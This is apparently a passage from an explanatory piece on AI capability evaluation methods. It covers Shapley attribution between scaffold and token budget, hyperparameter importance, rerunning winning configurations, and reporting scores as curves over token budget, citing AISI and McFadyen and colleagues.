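From a baseline of the simple scaffold and small budget, changing only the scaffold raises the score to 20%, changing only the budget raises it to 30%, and changing both raises it to 50%. Under Shapley's rule, the scaffold accounts for 15 of the 40 points gained and the budget for 25. These figures don't depend on how often evaluators use each configuration, but they do depend on the baseline, and both choices would get zero if the baseline were the best configuration.

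Wever and colleagues also compared the two measures by tuning only the two settings that each ranked as most important. Tuning the settings chosen by best reachable result led to better performance than tuning those chosen by variance. *PED-ANOVA* (2023) reports a case in which a standard variance analysis ranked a setting called TrivialAugment as the least important, even though tuning it was very important for getting from the top 10% of results into the top 1%.

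The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, so a search tends to overstate how well the winning configuration performs. The evaluator should rerun that configuration with fresh attempts and report the new score. Even then, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better configuration may exist.

If some laboratories report that a model crossed the threshold and others report that it didn't, target Shapley effects can still show which choices are most closely associated with the disagreement. But like ordinary Shapley effects, they don't estimate the model's ceiling.

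### Reporting a curve over budget

Both AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over the token budget. For a threshold decision, the curve is more useful than any single share because it shows how large a budget the model needs to cross the threshold. The next table gives estimates of that budget for the invented example with three budgets, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget between the tested values.

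| Threshold | Tokens needed, simple scaffold | Tokens needed, extended scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22 million | 3.4 million |
| 40% | More than 50 million | 17 million |

With only two budgets, the scaffold seemed to make no difference to whether the model reached 25%. The curves, which don't depend on $P$, show that the better scaffold cuts the budget needed to reach 25% by more than four-fifths. An evaluator should publish a separate curve for each scaffold, since a single curve wouldn't show this difference.

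McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors, and the low end about misuse by people with fewer resources. AISI adds that falling token prices will make large budgets more accessible. A threshold that only a well-funded group can reach this year may therefore be within many people's means later. A published curve lets readers reassess the risk without testing the same model again.

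A score at one small token budget is still reasonable for comparing successive models under the same tight limit. AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests so that results remain comparable over time, but it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Such a score is therefore a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

The evaluator should extend the curve until it flattens, if resources allow. Until then, its highest point is only a lower bound on the score the model can reach. In AISI's illustration, the score rises by an average of about 18 points per tenfold increase in budget, far above the one-point cutoff that McFadyen and colleagues use for a flat curve. Unless that curve had flattened sharply just before 50 million tokens, an evaluator with a threshold of 35% would have no grounds to conclude that the model stays below it.
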